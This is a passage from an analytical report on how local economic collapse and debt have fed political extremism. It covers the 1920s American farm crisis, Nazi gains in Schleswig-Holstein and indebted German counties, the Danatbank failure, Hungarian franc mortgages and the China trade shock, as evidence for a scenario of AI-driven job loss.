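Farmers first sought help through Congress. In 1921 farm-state senators from both parties formed the "farm bloc", with support from a new national lobby, the American Farm Bureau Federation. Within two years Congress had regulated meatpackers and grain trading, exempted farm cooperatives from parts of antitrust law and set up new federal banks for farm credit. Voters also punished the governing Republicans, who lost more than 70 seats in the House of Representatives in 1922.

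Two years later Senator Robert La Follette of Wisconsin ran for president as a Progressive, backed by farm groups and trade unions. His campaign against monopolies was populist in this report's sense, but it stayed within democratic rules. He won 16.6% of the vote and carried only his own state, though he came second in 11 others, nearly all in the West. The Republican president, Calvin Coolidge, won easily.

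The farm lobby then concentrated on the McNary–Haugen bills, which aimed to raise crop prices at home without cutting production. If wheat sold for $1.00 a bushel on the world market and a 42-cent tariff kept foreign wheat out, a federal agency would buy enough of the crop to push the American price up to $1.42 and sell the surplus abroad for $1.00. If a fifth of the crop went abroad, the loss would average 8.4 cents for every bushel grown (0.20 × 42 cents). Farmers would cover this with a fee and still receive about $1.34 a bushel. American consumers would pay more for bread, and farmers would have a reason to grow more wheat, enlarging the surplus. Congress passed versions of the bill in 1927 and 1928, but Coolidge vetoed both, objecting to price-fixing and to the overproduction the plan would encourage.

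Herbert Hoover, who succeeded him, had promised farmers relief in the 1928 campaign. In 1929 he called a special session of Congress, which created a Federal Farm Board to support crop prices and began to revise the tariff. Hoover wanted limited changes, mainly to help agriculture. But members of Congress traded votes to protect their own local industries, and the Smoot–Hawley Tariff of 1930 raised duties on many manufactured goods as well. More than a thousand economists urged Hoover to veto it. The tariff did little for wheat and cotton growers, who exported much of their crop and so depended on world prices. Canada and other countries retaliated against American goods.

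This is the closest the farm case comes to the fourth link of the chain, in which local distress damages national policy. It took almost ten years, and farmers were only partly responsible. The Republicans had favoured high tariffs long before 1920, and several senators from farm states fought the tariff increases for industry. Farm distress gave Congress an opportunity to revise the tariff, and the bargaining that followed produced a law that served many farmers badly.

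### The protests and laws of 1932–33

Farm income fell again between 1929 and 1932, by more than half, and this time some farmers turned to force. In August 1932 members of the Farmers' Holiday Association, led by Milo Reno of Iowa, blocked roads to keep food off the market until prices rose. At foreclosure sales, crowds scared off outside bidders, bought a neighbour's goods for a few cents and gave them back. In April 1933 farmers in Le Mars, Iowa, dragged a judge from his courtroom and put a rope around his neck when he refused to promise an end to foreclosures. The governor sent in the National Guard.

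These acts were extremist in method, but their aims were mostly limited to better prices and a halt to foreclosures. Governments soon granted much of this. Many states, including Iowa and Minnesota, suspended or delayed foreclosures. In May 1933 Congress passed the Agricultural Adjustment Act, which paid farmers to grow less. Since demand for food is inelastic, a smaller harvest would earn them more. The Act also provided money to refinance farm mortgages. Reno called off a national strike planned for that month, and another in the autumn won little support.

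The Banking Act of June 1933 created federal deposit insurance, which took effect the following January and at first covered up to $2,500 per depositor. The national banking panic of early 1933 prompted the law, but rural politics did much to shape it. Letting larger banks open branches could also have made banking safer, because a bad harvest in one county would not ruin a lender with branches elsewhere. Many farmers opposed this because they wanted bankers who depended on local business, and Illinois voters rejected branch banking in a 1924 referendum. Rajan and Ramcharan note that in 1932 the populist senator Huey Long led the defeat of a bill that would have let national banks open branches in every state. Federal insurance protected depositors while leaving the small banks in place, as its main champion in the House, Henry Steagall of Alabama, wanted.

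The failure of the state funds was a good reason to doubt federal deposit insurance, and President Roosevelt was reluctant to support it. Yet bank failures fell from about 4,000 in 1933 to fewer than 100 in 1934. Some of this improvement came because the weakest banks had already closed, but the federal scheme has lasted ever since. Congress could pass a good rule quickly during the crisis because it had debated deposit insurance bills since the 1880s.

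### Why democracy survived

The Ku Klux Klan, an extremist mass movement, had millions of members by the mid-1920s. But it recruited in growing cities as well as farm towns, so farm distress does not obviously explain its rise. Before 1932, farmers usually responded to the distress by lobbying, voting for insurgent candidates or leaving.

People could leave the land because the cities had jobs, and millions did during the decade. The partial recovery of incomes after 1921 must also have helped. Those who stayed had unusual political power because they were numerous and the Senate gives each state two seats regardless of population. Discontented farmers could win primaries in either major party and get some of what they wanted from Congress. The electoral system also worked against new parties. La Follette won 16.6% of the vote but only 13 of 531 electoral votes. In Germany, where many farmers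 turned to the Nazis, a party with a sixth of the vote would have won about a sixth of the seats in parliament.

One country's history cannot show which of these mattered most, but comparing the two slumps suggests that a local collapse is less dangerous politically while the rest of the economy is growing, as it would be in the AI scenario. Farm income fell by similar proportions in 1919–21 and 1929–32, but only the second fall led to large-scale organised violence. By then farmers had been in debt for a decade, and the urban jobs had disappeared too.

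### Did farm distress cause the Great Depression?

Farm distress preceded the Depression and probably made it worse, but there is little evidence that it was the main cause. Farm incomes were rising in the years before 1929, and by then farming produced only about a tenth of national income. Delli Gatti and colleagues' model shows how farmers unable to leave agriculture could weaken city economies, but the cities boomed for most of the 1920s, when this should have been happening. Most economic historians put more weight on the shrinking money supply, banking panics and the gold standard.

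Rural banks are the more plausible connection. Years of losses had left many of them weak, and the first wave of Depression bank failures, in late 1930, hit farming areas of the South and Midwest hard. The county studies cannot measure how much this affected the whole country, because comparing counties does not detect effects that were the same in every county.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

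The end of the wartime boom was the main cause of the farm crisis, and mechanisation was a secondary one. American farms had about 250,000 tractors in 1920 and about 920,000 in 1930, which added to the surplus, but prices had collapsed before farmers bought most of them. Many farmers bought machines because workers were already leaving for the cities. The case is therefore good evidence of what happens when a heavily indebted sector loses income, but much weaker evidence of whether a new technology would cause such a loss.

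Farmers had also borrowed against prices that lasted only a few years. An accountant or programmer with an ordinary mortgage has usually borrowed against a salary that had been stable for much longer, and owes a smaller share of the home's value than a farmer who paid 10% down at the peak owed on his land. But farm incomes soon recovered to their pre-boom level. If AI permanently replaced an occupation's work, its members' incomes might not recover, and even modest debts could become impossible to repay.

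The banks are the weakest part of the analogy. A typical rural bank in 1920 had one office, one kind of borrower and no federal deposit insurance. Many rural banks also could not borrow from the Federal Reserve. Larger banks with borrowers in many places could more easily survive the loss of one local industry. Deposit insurance also removes most people's reason to join a run. But if Messer and Rieder are right, many farmers withdrew their money because they needed it to live on, and insurance would not have stopped them. A bank in a town of laid-off professionals could lose deposits in the same way, and would then depend on how easily it could borrow elsewhere.

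## Historical statistics: farm debt, bank failures and extremist votes

American farmers turned to large-scale violence only in 1932, when the cities were in depression too. In Schleswig-Holstein, Germany's northernmost province, farmers held mass protests as early as January 1928 and began a tax strike that autumn. By 1929 a few of them were setting off bombs. The German economy grew in both 1927 and 1928, so the province is probably the closest historical case of extremism arising from a local crisis during national growth.

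### Schleswig-Holstein before the slump

The hyperinflation of 1923 wiped out German farmers' mortgages and the savings of the people who had lent to them. Farmers then borrowed again to rebuild, at interest rates of up to 12%, compared with 4–6% before the First World War. Lorenzen-Schmidt's *Landvolkbevægelsen i Slesvig-Holsten* reports that mortgage debt to Schleswig-Holstein's organised lenders grew from 167 million Reichsmarks in 1928 to 223 million in 1930. Taxes on farmland had also risen, from 6–11 marks a hectare in 1913–14 to 15–49 marks in 1926.

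Pig prices fell in 1926–27 and wheat prices between 1926 and 1928. The west coast marshlands suffered most because many farms there had specialised in one product, whereas mixed farms further east could fall back on others. Omland, Oddey and Otto-Morris report in *Man hatte ihr Vordringen erwartet* (2019) that forced sales of farm and forest land in the coastal district of Dithmarschen rose from 2 to 23 in 1927–28. Shops, craftsmen and inns lost business as farm families cut their spending.

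The table lists Lorenzen-Schmidt's count of forced farm auctions in the province alongside the election results in Omland's *Gegen das System!* (2008). The vote figures are percentages of all eligible voters, so they are lower than the usual shares of votes cast. The 1929 vote figure comes from a provincial election and the others from national ones.

| Year | Farms auctioned | Land auctioned (hectares) | Nazi vote, Schleswig-Holstein (%) | Nazi vote, Germany (%) |
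|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1924 | 1 | 8 | – | – |
| 1925 | 16 | 210 | – | – |
| 1926 | 45 | 919 | – | – |
| 1927 | 32 | 1,018 | – | – |
| 1928 | 64 | 850 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 1929 | 89 | 2,913 | about 7 | – |
| 1930 | 94 | 3,364 | 22.1 | 14.9 |
| 1931 | 135 | 2,931 | – | – |
| 1932 (July) | 190 (whole year) | 4,145 (whole year) | 44.3 | 31.1 |

On 28 January 1928 about 140,000 farmers, craftsmen and traders demonstrated across the province, mainly for changes to tax and trade policy. The national government responded with an emergency programme that fell far short of what the farmers expected. Deferring taxes kept the countryside fairly quiet until officials began collecting the arrears late in the year. Farmers then formed the Landvolk (roughly "country people") movement, whose supporters obstructed bailiffs and frightened off bidders at auctions. In the village of Beidenfleth they lit straw fires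 to stop officials taking two oxen as payment for unpaid taxes. The police seized the oxen soon afterwards, but angry farmers prevented their sale at Hamburg's cattle market and the animals were returned.

Few of the protesters can have lost a farm, since only 32 of the province's tens of thousands of farms went to auction in 1927. Fear of losing land must have brought out much of the crowd, together with lower incomes and higher taxes. Leicht observes that anxiety about losing jobs usually drives politics more than actual job losses do, and the same seems to be true of farms.

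Between April and September 1929, a group around the farmer Claus Heim planted 14 explosive devices, including one in the parliament building in Berlin. The bombs caused only material damage, and most supporters of the Landvolk movement rejected them as violent and useless. But the movement also had extremist aims. Its leaders wanted to replace the republic with an authoritarian state, and every issue of its newspaper contained antisemitic statements.

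### From protest to Nazi votes

The Nazi party treated the Landvolk as a rival and threatened to expel any member who took part, but it also adopted the movement's themes and used the protests to attract audiences to its own meetings. By autumn 1931 Heim was in prison and the movement was fading, and the Nazis took over disrupting auctions. *Only united can we escape certain ruin* (Otto-Morris, 2009) describes a second wave of farm protest across northern Germany from then until early 1933, which helped the party present itself as the farmers' most active defender.

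The timing of the votes shows how much support the Nazis could gain from the local crisis without a national one. In May 1928, four months after the mass protests, they won the votes of only 3% of the province's eligible voters. By the 1930 election, their share had risen by 19 points in the province and 13 points in Germany as a whole, so about two-thirds of the province's increase matched a national trend. The number of auctions barely changed between 1929 and 1930.

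Dithmarschen is stronger evidence for a local effect. The Nazis won nearly 18% of the vote there in 1928, when they were a fringe party almost everywhere else. In November 1929, before the national slump had become severe, they won 41% in the northern half of the district and 29% in the southern half. A local crisis during national growth could therefore create a small extremist stronghold.

Nazi campaigning and older beliefs also contributed to the party's support, alongside the farm crisis. In 1926 the regional Nazi leadership shifted its focus from city workers to the villages, beginning with Dithmarschen. The party's local groups there grew from 7 in 1926 to 33 in 1928, and some of its speakers campaigned in the local dialect. Omland found that 14 of the 20 places where the Nazis were strongest in March 1933 were also among the 20 where a nationalist, anti-modern regional party had been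 strongest in 1921, years before the farm crisis. The sociologist Rudolf Heberle, who interviewed people across the province in 1932–33 for *Landbevölkerung und Nationalsozialismus* (1963), warned readers not to expect a single definitive explanation.

### Farm debt across Germany

Data from one province are not enough to separate the effect of debt from these other influences. In *Debt Deflation and the Rise of the Nazi Party*, Albers, Kersting and Reiske (2026) compared counties across the country. They measured each county's exposure to debt deflation by how much its farmers owed and what they produced before the crisis.

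An imaginary example shows why both are necessary. Suppose three farms each have a revenue of 10,000 marks:

- The first pays 1,000 marks of interest a year, and the price of its product falls by 40%. Interest rises from 10% of its revenue to 17%.
- The second suffers the same fall in price but pays only 500 marks of interest, which rises from 5% to 8% of its revenue.
- The third pays 1,000 marks but sells a product whose price falls by only 10%. Interest rises from 10% to 11%.

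Heavy debt does the most harm where prices also collapse. Farmers had taken on their debts and chosen their products before the slump, so the Nazis' later success could not have caused either.

In counties where exposure was one standard deviation higher, the Nazi gain between 1928 and 1932 was larger by about a fifth of a standard deviation. If both measures follow a bell curve, a rise from the 50th to the 84th percentile for exposure corresponds to a rise from the 50th to only about the 58th percentile for Nazi gains. This effect accounts for roughly 4% of the variation between counties (0.2 squared), so debt deflation explains little of why the party grew faster in some places than in others. It could still have won the party many votes, because it affected farmers almost everywhere. *Losing the Country* (Albers, Kersting and Reiske, 2024), an earlier version of the study, estimated that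 debt deflation raised the Nazi share of the rural vote by more than 8 percentage points.

The effect remained when Albers and colleagues controlled for lost income, unemployment and government austerity. These controls matter because heavily indebted counties might simply have been poorer or have lost more jobs. *Economic debts and political gains* (1992) had also linked Nazi votes to debt, among businesses as well as farms. Most of the extra Nazi voters that Albers and colleagues identified came from agrarian and conservative parties, which had long claimed to speak for farmers but had failed to protect them.

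### Would less debt have kept Hitler out?

Albers and colleagues also calculate that without debt deflation, the Nazis would have been too weak to stop less extreme parties from forming a majority coalition. They conclude that rural debt deflation was "a plausibly necessary condition" for Hitler's rise to power.

The seats won in July 1932 allow a rough test. The Reichstag, the national parliament, had 608 members, so a majority needed 305. The Nazis held 230 seats and the Communists 89, and neither would support a democratic government. All the other parties together held 289, which was 16 too few. Seats were proportional to votes, so these parties needed to take about 2.6% of the national vote from the Nazis (16 ÷ 608). If a third of voters were rural, a change of 8 points in the rural vote is worth about 2.7 points nationally:

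8 × 1/3 ≈ 2.7

The claim is therefore arithmetically possible, but only just. It is more plausible arithmetically for the election of November 1932, when the Nazis and Communists held 296 of 584 seats and a shift of five seats to other parties would have left them with less than half.

The political argument is much less convincing. A majority in July would have required every other party, from the Social Democrats to the German National People's Party, a conservative party with 37 seats. That party was hostile to the republic and had formed a common front with Hitler in 1931. Without the German National People's Party, the rest had 252 seats and needed another 53, or almost 9% of the national vote. Farmers' votes would not have helped much to replace its seats, because if debt deflation drew voters away from conservative and agrarian parties, many of them would otherwise have stayed with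 this same party.

Parties with enough seats for a majority may also fail to form a government. Germany's last majority coalition broke up in March 1930 in a dispute over unemployment insurance, when the Nazis had 12 of 491 seats. Chancellors then governed mainly through emergency decrees signed by President Paul von Hindenburg, who appointed Hitler chancellor in January 1933 although the Nazis and their allies had no majority. With fewer seats, the Nazis would have had a weaker claim to the post, but the decision did not depend on seats alone.

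Even if debt deflation was necessary, it need not have been the main cause. With a margin of only 16 seats, any factor worth three points of the vote can be called necessary, and there may have been several such factors. In *Averting the Nazi Seizure of Power* (2004), Stögbauer and Komlos ran a similar thought experiment with unemployment, asking how much lower it would have had to be in the districts where Nazi support grew fastest.

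### The failure of Danatbank

Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank, failed in July 1931. The textile firm Nordwolle had gone bankrupt owing it a sum equal to 80% of the bank's capital. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the run spread to the rest of the banking system.

Doerr, Gissler and colleagues (2021), in *Financial crises and political radicalization*, used Danatbank's failure to measure the political effect of a credit shock. They collected records of bank branches and of the banks used by 5,610 companies to identify which towns had depended on Danatbank before the crisis. Firms tended to stay with one bank for years, so they could not easily replace a lender that failed. Among about 400 firms with payroll records, those connected to Danatbank cut their wage bills by an additional 25%. Incomes in the exposed towns fell by 7.8 percentage points more than the average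 decline of 14 points.

Exposure to Danatbank raised the Nazi vote by as much as 2.9 percentage points between September 1930 and July 1932, or 15% of the party's average gain. The effect does not seem to reflect earlier economic trouble or growing Nazi support in the places where Danatbank lent. Exposed towns had not voted more for the party than other towns in any earlier election, including that of 1930, when the depression had begun. The bank's corporate borrowers had been no more indebted than those of the other large banks. Doerr and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only the connections that firms and towns had to the bank in 1921, before it expanded, and the results were almost the same. This is among the best evidence that a financial shock can cause extremist voting, though most of the Nazi gain, even in exposed towns, had other causes.

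The effect depended heavily on local history. Danatbank's failure added about 6 points to the Nazi gain in towns that had persecuted Jews in the Middle Ages or voted for antisemitic parties before 1914. The bank's head, Jakob Goldschmidt, was Jewish. Newspapers had singled out him and his bank as central to the crisis, and Nazi propaganda presented the crisis as proof that Jews controlled finance. People who already held antisemitic beliefs were probably more willing to accept that claim.

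Dresdner Bank, which was almost as large as Danatbank, collapsed in the same crisis and did similar damage to the towns that depended on it. But the public blamed it less, and the Nazi vote in those towns did not surge as it did in the towns that depended on Danatbank. If lost income alone had driven people to the Nazis, the two failures should have had similar effects. This compares only two banks, which may have differed in other ways, but the difference in votes is hard to explain unless blame played some role.

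The hostility continued after the elections. Towns more exposed to Danatbank had more attacks on synagogues in 1938 and deported a larger proportion of their Jewish residents.

### Austerity and unemployment

The government also made the slump worse between 1930 and 1932, when Chancellor Heinrich Brüning raised taxes and cut public spending, including civil servants' pay. Ettmeier, Kriwoluzky and colleagues (2025) estimate that these measures reduced Germany's GDP by more than 4% and put almost two million more people out of work.

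Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2017), in *Austerity and the rise of the Nazi party*, compared 1,024 districts with different combinations of tax rises and spending cuts. Where austerity was one standard deviation more severe, the Nazi vote was 2 to 5 percentage points higher, depending on the election and the measure of austerity. They suggest that with a less restrictive budget, Hitler might not have been able to form his majority coalition after the election of March 1933. Albers and colleagues make a similar claim about farm debt. The two explanations are compatible, since a farmer could face higher taxes and a heavier mortgage in the same year.

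Unemployment had a different political effect. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues found that districts with more unemployment voted more for the Communists. The pattern was less clear among individuals. Omland estimates that in Schleswig-Holstein in March 1933, 32% of unemployed workers voted Communist and 30% voted Nazi. But the Nazis' most reliable supporters in the province were farmers, shopkeepers and other self-employed people, and the relatives who worked for them.

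In Germany, debt drove people to the far right. Unemployment also led to extremism, but it drove people more to the far left. The Communists, like the Nazis, rejected parliamentary democracy, and the Nazis could not have blocked a majority in 1932 without the Communists' seats.

The collapse of world trade shows how the two kinds of loss could be connected. Brey and Facchini (2023) found that Nazi support grew less in the counties that lost the most export business, which they attribute to the party's economic policies. But people in those industrial areas bought less food, which spread the hardship to the surrounding farmland. The Nazis gained support there by promising to help agriculture and blaming Jewish middlemen for farmers' troubles.

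### Beyond Germany

Germany is the most studied case because the outcome was so terrible, and for the same reason it may not be typical. A fairer test includes crises after which nothing dramatic happened. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) covers more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. After a financial crisis, the vote share of far-right parties rose by about 30% on average, for example from 6% to about 8%. Governments also lost seats, parliaments became more fragmented and street protests became more common. Most of these effects faded within ten years.

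Ordinary recessions had no such effect on the far-right vote. Funke and colleagues did not find the same pattern after other kinds of severe economic shock either, which suggests that the depth of financial crises does not fully explain it. Doerr and colleagues caution that comparisons between countries are difficult to interpret, because countries with banking crises often have other problems at the same time. The far-right category also includes modern parties that compete within democratic rules, so part of the increase is populism in this report's terms, and the average is a poor measure of how often democracy itself was in danger.

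Hungary provides more precise evidence. Before 2008, many Hungarian households took out mortgages in Swiss francs because the interest rates were lower than on loans in forints, the national currency. The forint then fell sharply. A family that had borrowed 50,000 francs at 150 forints to the franc owed 7.5 million forints. When the franc rose to 200 forints, the family owed 10 million, although its house and wages were the same. Neighbours with forint loans lived through the same recession without this extra debt.

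Gyöngyösi and Verner, in *Financial Crisis, Creditor-Debtor Conflict, and Populism*, found that the far-right vote rose more in places where households had borrowed more in foreign currency. The main beneficiary was Jobbik, a party hostile to Roma and Jews that promised relief for mortgage borrowers. Its national vote rose from about 2% in 2006, when it ran in an alliance, to nearly 17% in 2010. Doerr and colleagues regard this as "pocketbook voting", in which people choose the party that offers them money. That would explain why debtors moved to Jobbik even if they had not become more prejudiced. Jobbik did not win power, but Viktor Orbán's new government made the banks bear part of the cost of these loans.

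### Why debt might matter more than a lost job

Together, these studies make it likely that credit losses help the far right more than job losses alone do. There are several plausible reasons. A person who loses a job may find another, but a forced sale can take a home or a family farm for good. Debt can also ruin people who are still working, including business owners with some standing in their community. Debtors know who their creditor is, and a party can more easily promise to cancel their debts or stop an auction than to find employers for people who are out of work.

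Credit losses alone are not enough to produce widespread extremist support. When rural American banks failed in the 1920s, farmers could still win concessions from the two main parties, and no extremist party took over. In Schleswig-Holstein, by contrast, many farmers concluded that their old parties and associations had failed them, and an extremist party was already organising in the villages. The comparison between Danatbank and Dresdner Bank suggests that extremist support also depends on whether people can connect their losses to a group they already distrust.

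If AI ruined an occupation, the third link in the chain would therefore depend partly on whether people lost their homes and businesses as well as their work, and partly on whom they blamed. AI companies would be an obvious target, but German voters in 1931 did not decide whom to blame on the economic facts alone.

### National crises and local ones

Almost all of this evidence comes from countries in a general slump. The German studies of debt, banks and austerity compare badly hit places with less damaged ones that were also suffering. Hungary was also in a deep recession when its currency fell. An indebted region in a prosperous country might react less strongly, as American farmers did in the 1920s.

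The studies also use data on places more often than on individual voters. A county with heavy farm debt may have voted for the Nazis because its indebted farmers did, or because their neighbours feared falling into debt too. The difference would matter for policy, since debt relief would calm the indebted farmers more directly than their neighbours.

Size limits the direct political effect of a local collapse as well. Schleswig-Holstein had about 1.1 million eligible voters in 1932, or roughly 2.5% of the German electorate. Nazi support there in July was 13.2 points above the national level. Even if the local farm crisis had caused that entire gap, it would have added only about a third of a percentage point to the party's national support:

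13.2 × 0.025 = 0.33

The province may have had more influence as a testing ground. Omland counts it among the places where the Nazis pioneered the rural campaigning they later used across Germany. When farm prices collapsed nationwide after 1929, the party already had experience winning over indebted farmers.

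## A natural experiment: Chinese imports, local jobs and votes in the United States

Unlike the German and Hungarian crises, the China shock damaged some local economies while the rest of the country did well. Inflation-adjusted US imports from China grew from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, and the national economy grew in most of those years. Over roughly the same period, the share of working-age Americans with a manufacturing job fell from 12.6% to 8.4%.

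Economists had expected trade with low-wage countries to do only modest harm. In the models of the time, people who lost factory jobs would move to other industries or regions, spreading the damage thinly across the country. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) tested this in *The China Syndrome* by comparing 722 commuting zones that cover the mainland United States.

### The shift-share design

No statistics record how much Chinese competition the factories of a particular town face. The three economists estimated it from the growth of Chinese imports in each industry nationally and the industries each place started with. Economists call this a shift-share design. The "shifts" are the national changes, and the "shares" are the local weights:

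exposure of place *i* = the sum over all industries *j* of (*L*ᵢⱼ ÷ *L*ⱼ) × (Δ*M*ⱼ ÷ *L*ᵢ)

Here *L*ᵢⱼ is the number of people in place *i* who worked in industry *j* at the start, *L*ⱼ is the industry's national employment, Δ*M*ⱼ is the growth in Chinese imports of its products, and *L*ᵢ is total employment in the place. A town with 1% of the country's furniture workers is assigned 1% of the growth in furniture imports. Dividing by *L*ᵢ converts this to dollars per worker.

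Suppose furniture makers employ 500,000 people nationally and yearly imports of Chinese furniture rise by $10 billion, while food processors face no new Chinese competition. Suppose also that two towns each have 50,000 workers, 5,000 of them in factories.

| | Furniture town | Food town |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture workers | 4,000 | 1,500 |
| Food-processing workers | 1,000 | 3,500 |
| Share of all US furniture workers | 0.8% | 0.3% |
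| Import growth assigned to the town | $80 million | $30 million |
| Exposure per worker | $1,600 | $600 |

The towns depend equally on manufacturing, so a general decline of factory work would affect both. The furniture town is more exposed to Chinese imports only because it specialises in furniture. In the real data, the size of the manufacturing sector explains less than a quarter of the differences in exposure between places, and the main estimates control for that size.

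The formula alone could still mislead, because in a housing boom Americans buy more furniture from every source, so imports and local factory jobs rise together and the imports look harmless. Autor and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a second variable that should reflect only the Chinese side of the change. They recalculated each local area's exposure using the growth of Chinese imports into eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, and the area's mix of industries ten years earlier. An American housing boom has little effect on German purchases of Chinese furniture. If Chinese imports surge in all these countries at once, the likely cause is in China, where factories were becoming more productive and the government was dismantling central planning.

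The calculation then predicts each American commuting zone's exposure from the other countries' imports, and relates changes in local jobs to the predicted part only. With this instrument, an extra $1,000 of exposure per worker is associated with a fall in manufacturing employment of 0.60% of the working-age population, compared with 0.17% without it.

### Jobs, wages and benefits

The $1,000 gap between the invented towns is realistic. Between 2000 and 2007, exposure grew by about $1,000 more in a commuting zone at the 75th percentile than in one at the 25th.

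If each town has 70,000 people of working age, the estimates imply that the furniture town loses about 420 more factory jobs than the food town. It also loses about 125 more jobs outside manufacturing, though that figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Of the roughly 540 additional people out of work, about 155 are looking for a job. The other 385 are not, so the unemployment rate does not count them. For each $1,000 of exposure, the employment rate fell by 1.11 percentage points among people who had never attended college and by 0.42 points among those who had.

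Average weekly earnings fell by about 0.8%. The drop was in jobs outside manufacturing, probably because local services lost customers while former factory workers competed for the remaining jobs. Average factory pay did not fall, perhaps because the lowest-paid workers lost their jobs first.

Households lost $549 a year in wages per working-age adult. Government benefits rose by only $58 per resident, mostly through medical, retirement and disability programmes. The scheme meant for people displaced by trade provided just 23 cents of that.

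Few people seem to have left. With full controls, exposure had no detectable effect on the working-age population, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 1.5%.

These losses are real but much smaller than those in the imaginary commuting zone at the start of this report, which lost 19% of its jobs. A fall of less than one percentage point in the employment rate is not a collapse. Even with $5,000 more exposure per worker, a place's employment rate would fall by about four points if the effect is proportional. The China shock is good evidence that local harm can persist while a country grows, but weaker evidence about what happens when most of a town's main industry disappears.

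### Other possible causes

The factory towns most exposed to Chinese imports began to decline relative to other places when the imports arrived, which suggests the imports were not just filling a gap left by an earlier decline. Autor and colleagues checked this by looking at the same places in earlier decades. In the 1970s, these places did better than others in manufacturing employment. In the 1980s they did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

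Automation is harder to rule out. If new technology was weakening the same industries in every rich country, Chinese imports would have risen in all of them, and the instrument would not separate the effects of automation from those of Chinese competition. The study acknowledges this possibility. One piece of evidence against it is that productivity in Chinese manufacturing grew by an estimated 8% a year between 1998 and 2007, about twice the American rate. The estimates also control for the share of local jobs that consist of routine tasks, which are the easiest to computerise.

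Another objection is that the 2013 study allowed for similarities between places in the same state but not between distant places with the same industries. *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (Park, 2026) explains that this can make results look more certain than they are. Two furniture towns in different states, for example, face the same import shock, and anything else that happens to the furniture industry also affects both, so they are not really two independent pieces of evidence.

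*Shift-Share Designs* (2018) recalculated the margins of error. Its estimates relate jobs directly to the instrument, so their size can't be compared with the figures above. For total employment, the original method gave an effect of −0.49, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.64 to −0.34. The two corrected intervals, −0.79 to −0.18 and −1.08 to −0.25, are two to three times as wide, but both still exclude zero. The effect on manufacturing jobs also remained distinguishable from zero. The finding that imports destroyed local jobs is therefore fairly secure, though the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

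This correction can overturn weaker results. Park found that a well-known estimate of the effect of Chinese imports on European votes was no longer statistically significant once the method was adapted properly.

### How many jobs did the country lose?

Autor and colleagues estimated the national effect by multiplying the local effect by the average growth in exposure. Taken at face value, Chinese imports would account for 44% of the fall in the manufacturing employment rate between 1990 and 2007. But the researchers calculated that only 48% of the variation in import growth came from changes in Chinese supply, so they counted only that share of the effect. This gave a loss of 1.53 million manufacturing jobs, 982,000 of them after 2000. Without this reduction, the estimate would be about 3.2 million.

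The three economists published a higher estimate in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, a 2025 essay for the Washington think tank Equitable Growth. They put the loss at 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007 alone, about a quarter of the decline in those years. Their published figures for that period range from roughly 1 to 2 million.

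None of these figures is a measured national total, because this method, like the county studies of the 1920s, only compares places. Suppose the furniture town ends up with 540 fewer jobs than the food town. It may have lost 540 while the food town lost none. Or cheaper imports may have left shoppers everywhere with more money to spend, which created 300 jobs in each town, so the furniture town lost only 240 overall and the food town gained 300. The gap is 540 in both cases, but the two towns together lose 540 jobs in the first and gain 60 in the second.

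Trade with China did bring some gains. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that Chinese competition lowered consumer prices. Imports can also help firms that buy components. In Japan, areas specialising in industries with large import growth from China gained jobs, because their factories bought Chinese parts and exported more. Germany and Switzerland lost fewer jobs than the United States or Britain because their exports to China grew strongly.

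American firms also adapted by moving jobs between locations. According to research that Equitable Growth cites, about 40% of the shift from manufacturing to other work took place inside such firms. Many of the lost jobs were in production in poorer parts of the South, while many of the new ones were in design, management and marketing in richer, better-educated areas. This limits the national loss but does little for production workers laid off in the South.

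Estimating a national total requires a model of the whole economy, and the result depends on assumptions such as how easily people move. The later work by Autor and colleagues supports models in which people move little and often stay out of work for a long time.

### Places recovered, but their original workers did not

The first studies only covered years up to 2007, too early to show whether the damage lasted. *Places versus people* used Census Bureau records to follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019, so it could separate what happened to a town from what happened to the people who had been working there.

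The factory jobs did not return. By 2019, manufacturing employment had fallen by 1.4% of the original working-age population, or about one in seven manufacturing workers, for each standard deviation of additional exposure. But growth in other jobs had fully offset the loss by 2013, so by the number of jobs alone, the more exposed places had recovered. After that, they added jobs faster than less exposed places.

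Most of the new jobs went to people other than those who had lost work. Many of the new workers had been children in 2000, and others were immigrants taking their first American job. Women accounted for more than three-quarters of the net growth in employment. The new jobs were mainly in shops, restaurants, health care and schools, and about two-thirds of the overall growth came from jobs in the lowest third of the earnings distribution. The share of residents with a job remained lower than it would have been without the import competition, because the population grew faster than employment.

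Most of the original factory workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired, but their earnings grew more slowly than those of similar workers elsewhere. Others stopped working, and only a few moved to jobs in other sectors. The best-paid third had largely caught up by 2019, but workers in the lowest-paid third were much less likely to have a job.

Exposed workers also became less likely to move away, the opposite of what standard models predict. White men accounted for all of this change. Equitable Growth lists several possible reasons, including family ties, attachment to a place, lower living costs after the shock and lack of money to move. The last resembles the mobility trap in Delli Gatti and colleagues' model, but the data do not show how much it contributed. Falling wages elsewhere could also have discouraged people from moving, since many places with similar industries were in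 trouble at the same time.

This evidence suggests that a region can recover while the grievance from the shock persists. Many farmers who lost their income in the 1920s left for the cities, but the factory workers of the 2000s mostly stayed. They kept voting there as they grew older, while new people took different, often worse-paid jobs.

### Donations, television and elections

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, asked whether these places also changed politically. They used nearly the same design, but measured exposure by the growth in China's share of the American market for each industry's products. Because congressional districts often cut across commuting zones, the researchers divided the country into 3,772 pieces, each the part of one county that lies in one district. They then gave each piece the import shock of its commuting zone.

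The table compares a place at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. The *t*-value is the size of an estimate divided by its standard error. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its *t*-value is about 2 or more.

| Outcome | Extra change in the more exposed place | *t*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News share of the cable news audience, 2004–12 | +5.2 points | 2.0 |
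| Donations from liberal donors, 2002–10 | about +35% | 2.3 |
| Donations from conservative donors, 2002–10 | about +23% | 1.7 |
| Voter turnout in congressional elections, 2002–10 | +2.6 points | 2.7 |
| Chance of electing a Republican to Congress, 2002–10 | +11.8 points | 2.0 |
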